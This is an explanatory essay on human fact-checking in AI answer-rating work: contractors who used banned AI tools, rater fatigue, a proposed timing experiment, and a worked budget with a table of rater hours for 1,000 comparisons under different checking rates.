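Some raters have handed part of their work to AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) summarises a 404 Media investigation into contractors who reviewed OpenAI-related outputs. Their employers fired them or removed them from projects for using AI tools despite explicit bans. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, an AI's opinion enters the data as a person's. But a rater who used a banned tool may still have checked the facts and used the tool only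 to write up a critique.

The evidence on fatigue is also indirect. One survey participant said that pressure to meet time estimates led colleagues to overwork and burn out, and a Telus worker said the job could be so mentally draining that they had to stop altogether. Much of the Telus worker's strain came from violent material, which a rater checking ordinary factual answers would see less often. Neither account shows whether people miss more false claims as a shift goes on.

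The experiments on evidence don't fill this gap. Wen, Krishna and Nguyen gave people two or three minutes per item but didn't compare shorter limits with longer ones. Google DeepMind's bonus experiment comes closer, because its raters slowed down without becoming significantly more accurate overall. But they chose their own pace, so it didn't test what happens when people have to rush.

A better test would randomly assign raters three, five or 10 minutes per answer and spread planted errors evenly through their shifts. Researchers could then compare how often raters catch errors and how often they flag correct claims, by time limit and by hour of work. Some companies may already have part of this data. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, so Telus could check whether those scores fall late in a shift.

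### Budgeting for checks

A rater comparing two answers with six claims each would have 12 claims to check. At the 2.53 minutes per claim that Si's participants took with retrieved paragraphs, this would take about 30 minutes and cost about $7.50 in wages at $15 an hour. At the 1.01 minutes they took with ChatGPT's explanation, it would take about 12 minutes and cost about $3.00. WebGPT's raters averaged 10 minutes for a whole comparison, which would cost about $2.50 at the same wage. These figures exclude the contractor's fees and the cost of checking the raters' work.

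These times are for different tasks. Si's participants judged separate claims, each with its own long set of paragraphs. In a real answer, one passage may support several claims, so checking all 12 could take less than 30 minutes. But Si's times don't include reading two full answers or choosing between them. WebGPT's 10 minutes include both, though its raters could skip the claim-by-claim marks in most tasks. People using the 12-minute method also relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations.

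A developer could reduce the hours by checking every claim in only some of the comparisons. The table shows the total hours for 1,000 comparisons if a full check takes 30 minutes. In the second column, the other comparisons would take 10 minutes each, like WebGPT's. In the third, they would take a minute and a half each, which is about the most that Hosking's raters spent scoring a pair without references.

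| Comparisons checked in full | Hours if the rest take 10 minutes | Hours if the rest take 1.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 25 |
| 10% | 200 | 73 |
| 25% | 250 | 144 |
| All | 500 | 500 |

Fact-checking 10% of comparisons adds a fifth to the budget if ordinary comparisons are slow, but nearly triples it if they are quick. This may be one reason programmes with three-minute deadlines ask for so little checking.

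Sampling at random saves money but doesn't make each hour of checking more productive. Suppose a full check raises the chance of choosing the accurate answer by five percentage points, as in the earlier calculation based on Kim's results. Checking 100 comparisons would then produce five additional accurate choices, and checking all 1,000 would produce 50. If each check adds 20 minutes, each additional accurate choice would take almost seven hours in both cases. To get more from the same budget, the developer would have to pick comparisons in which a check is more likely to change the verdict, such as those where the two answers contradict each other on a fact.

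A random sample is more useful for measuring the quality of the unchecked ratings. If raters chose an answer before and after the full check, the developer could count how often checking changed their minds. If it changed 20 of 100 verdicts, the rate for the whole batch would probably be between 12% and 28%.
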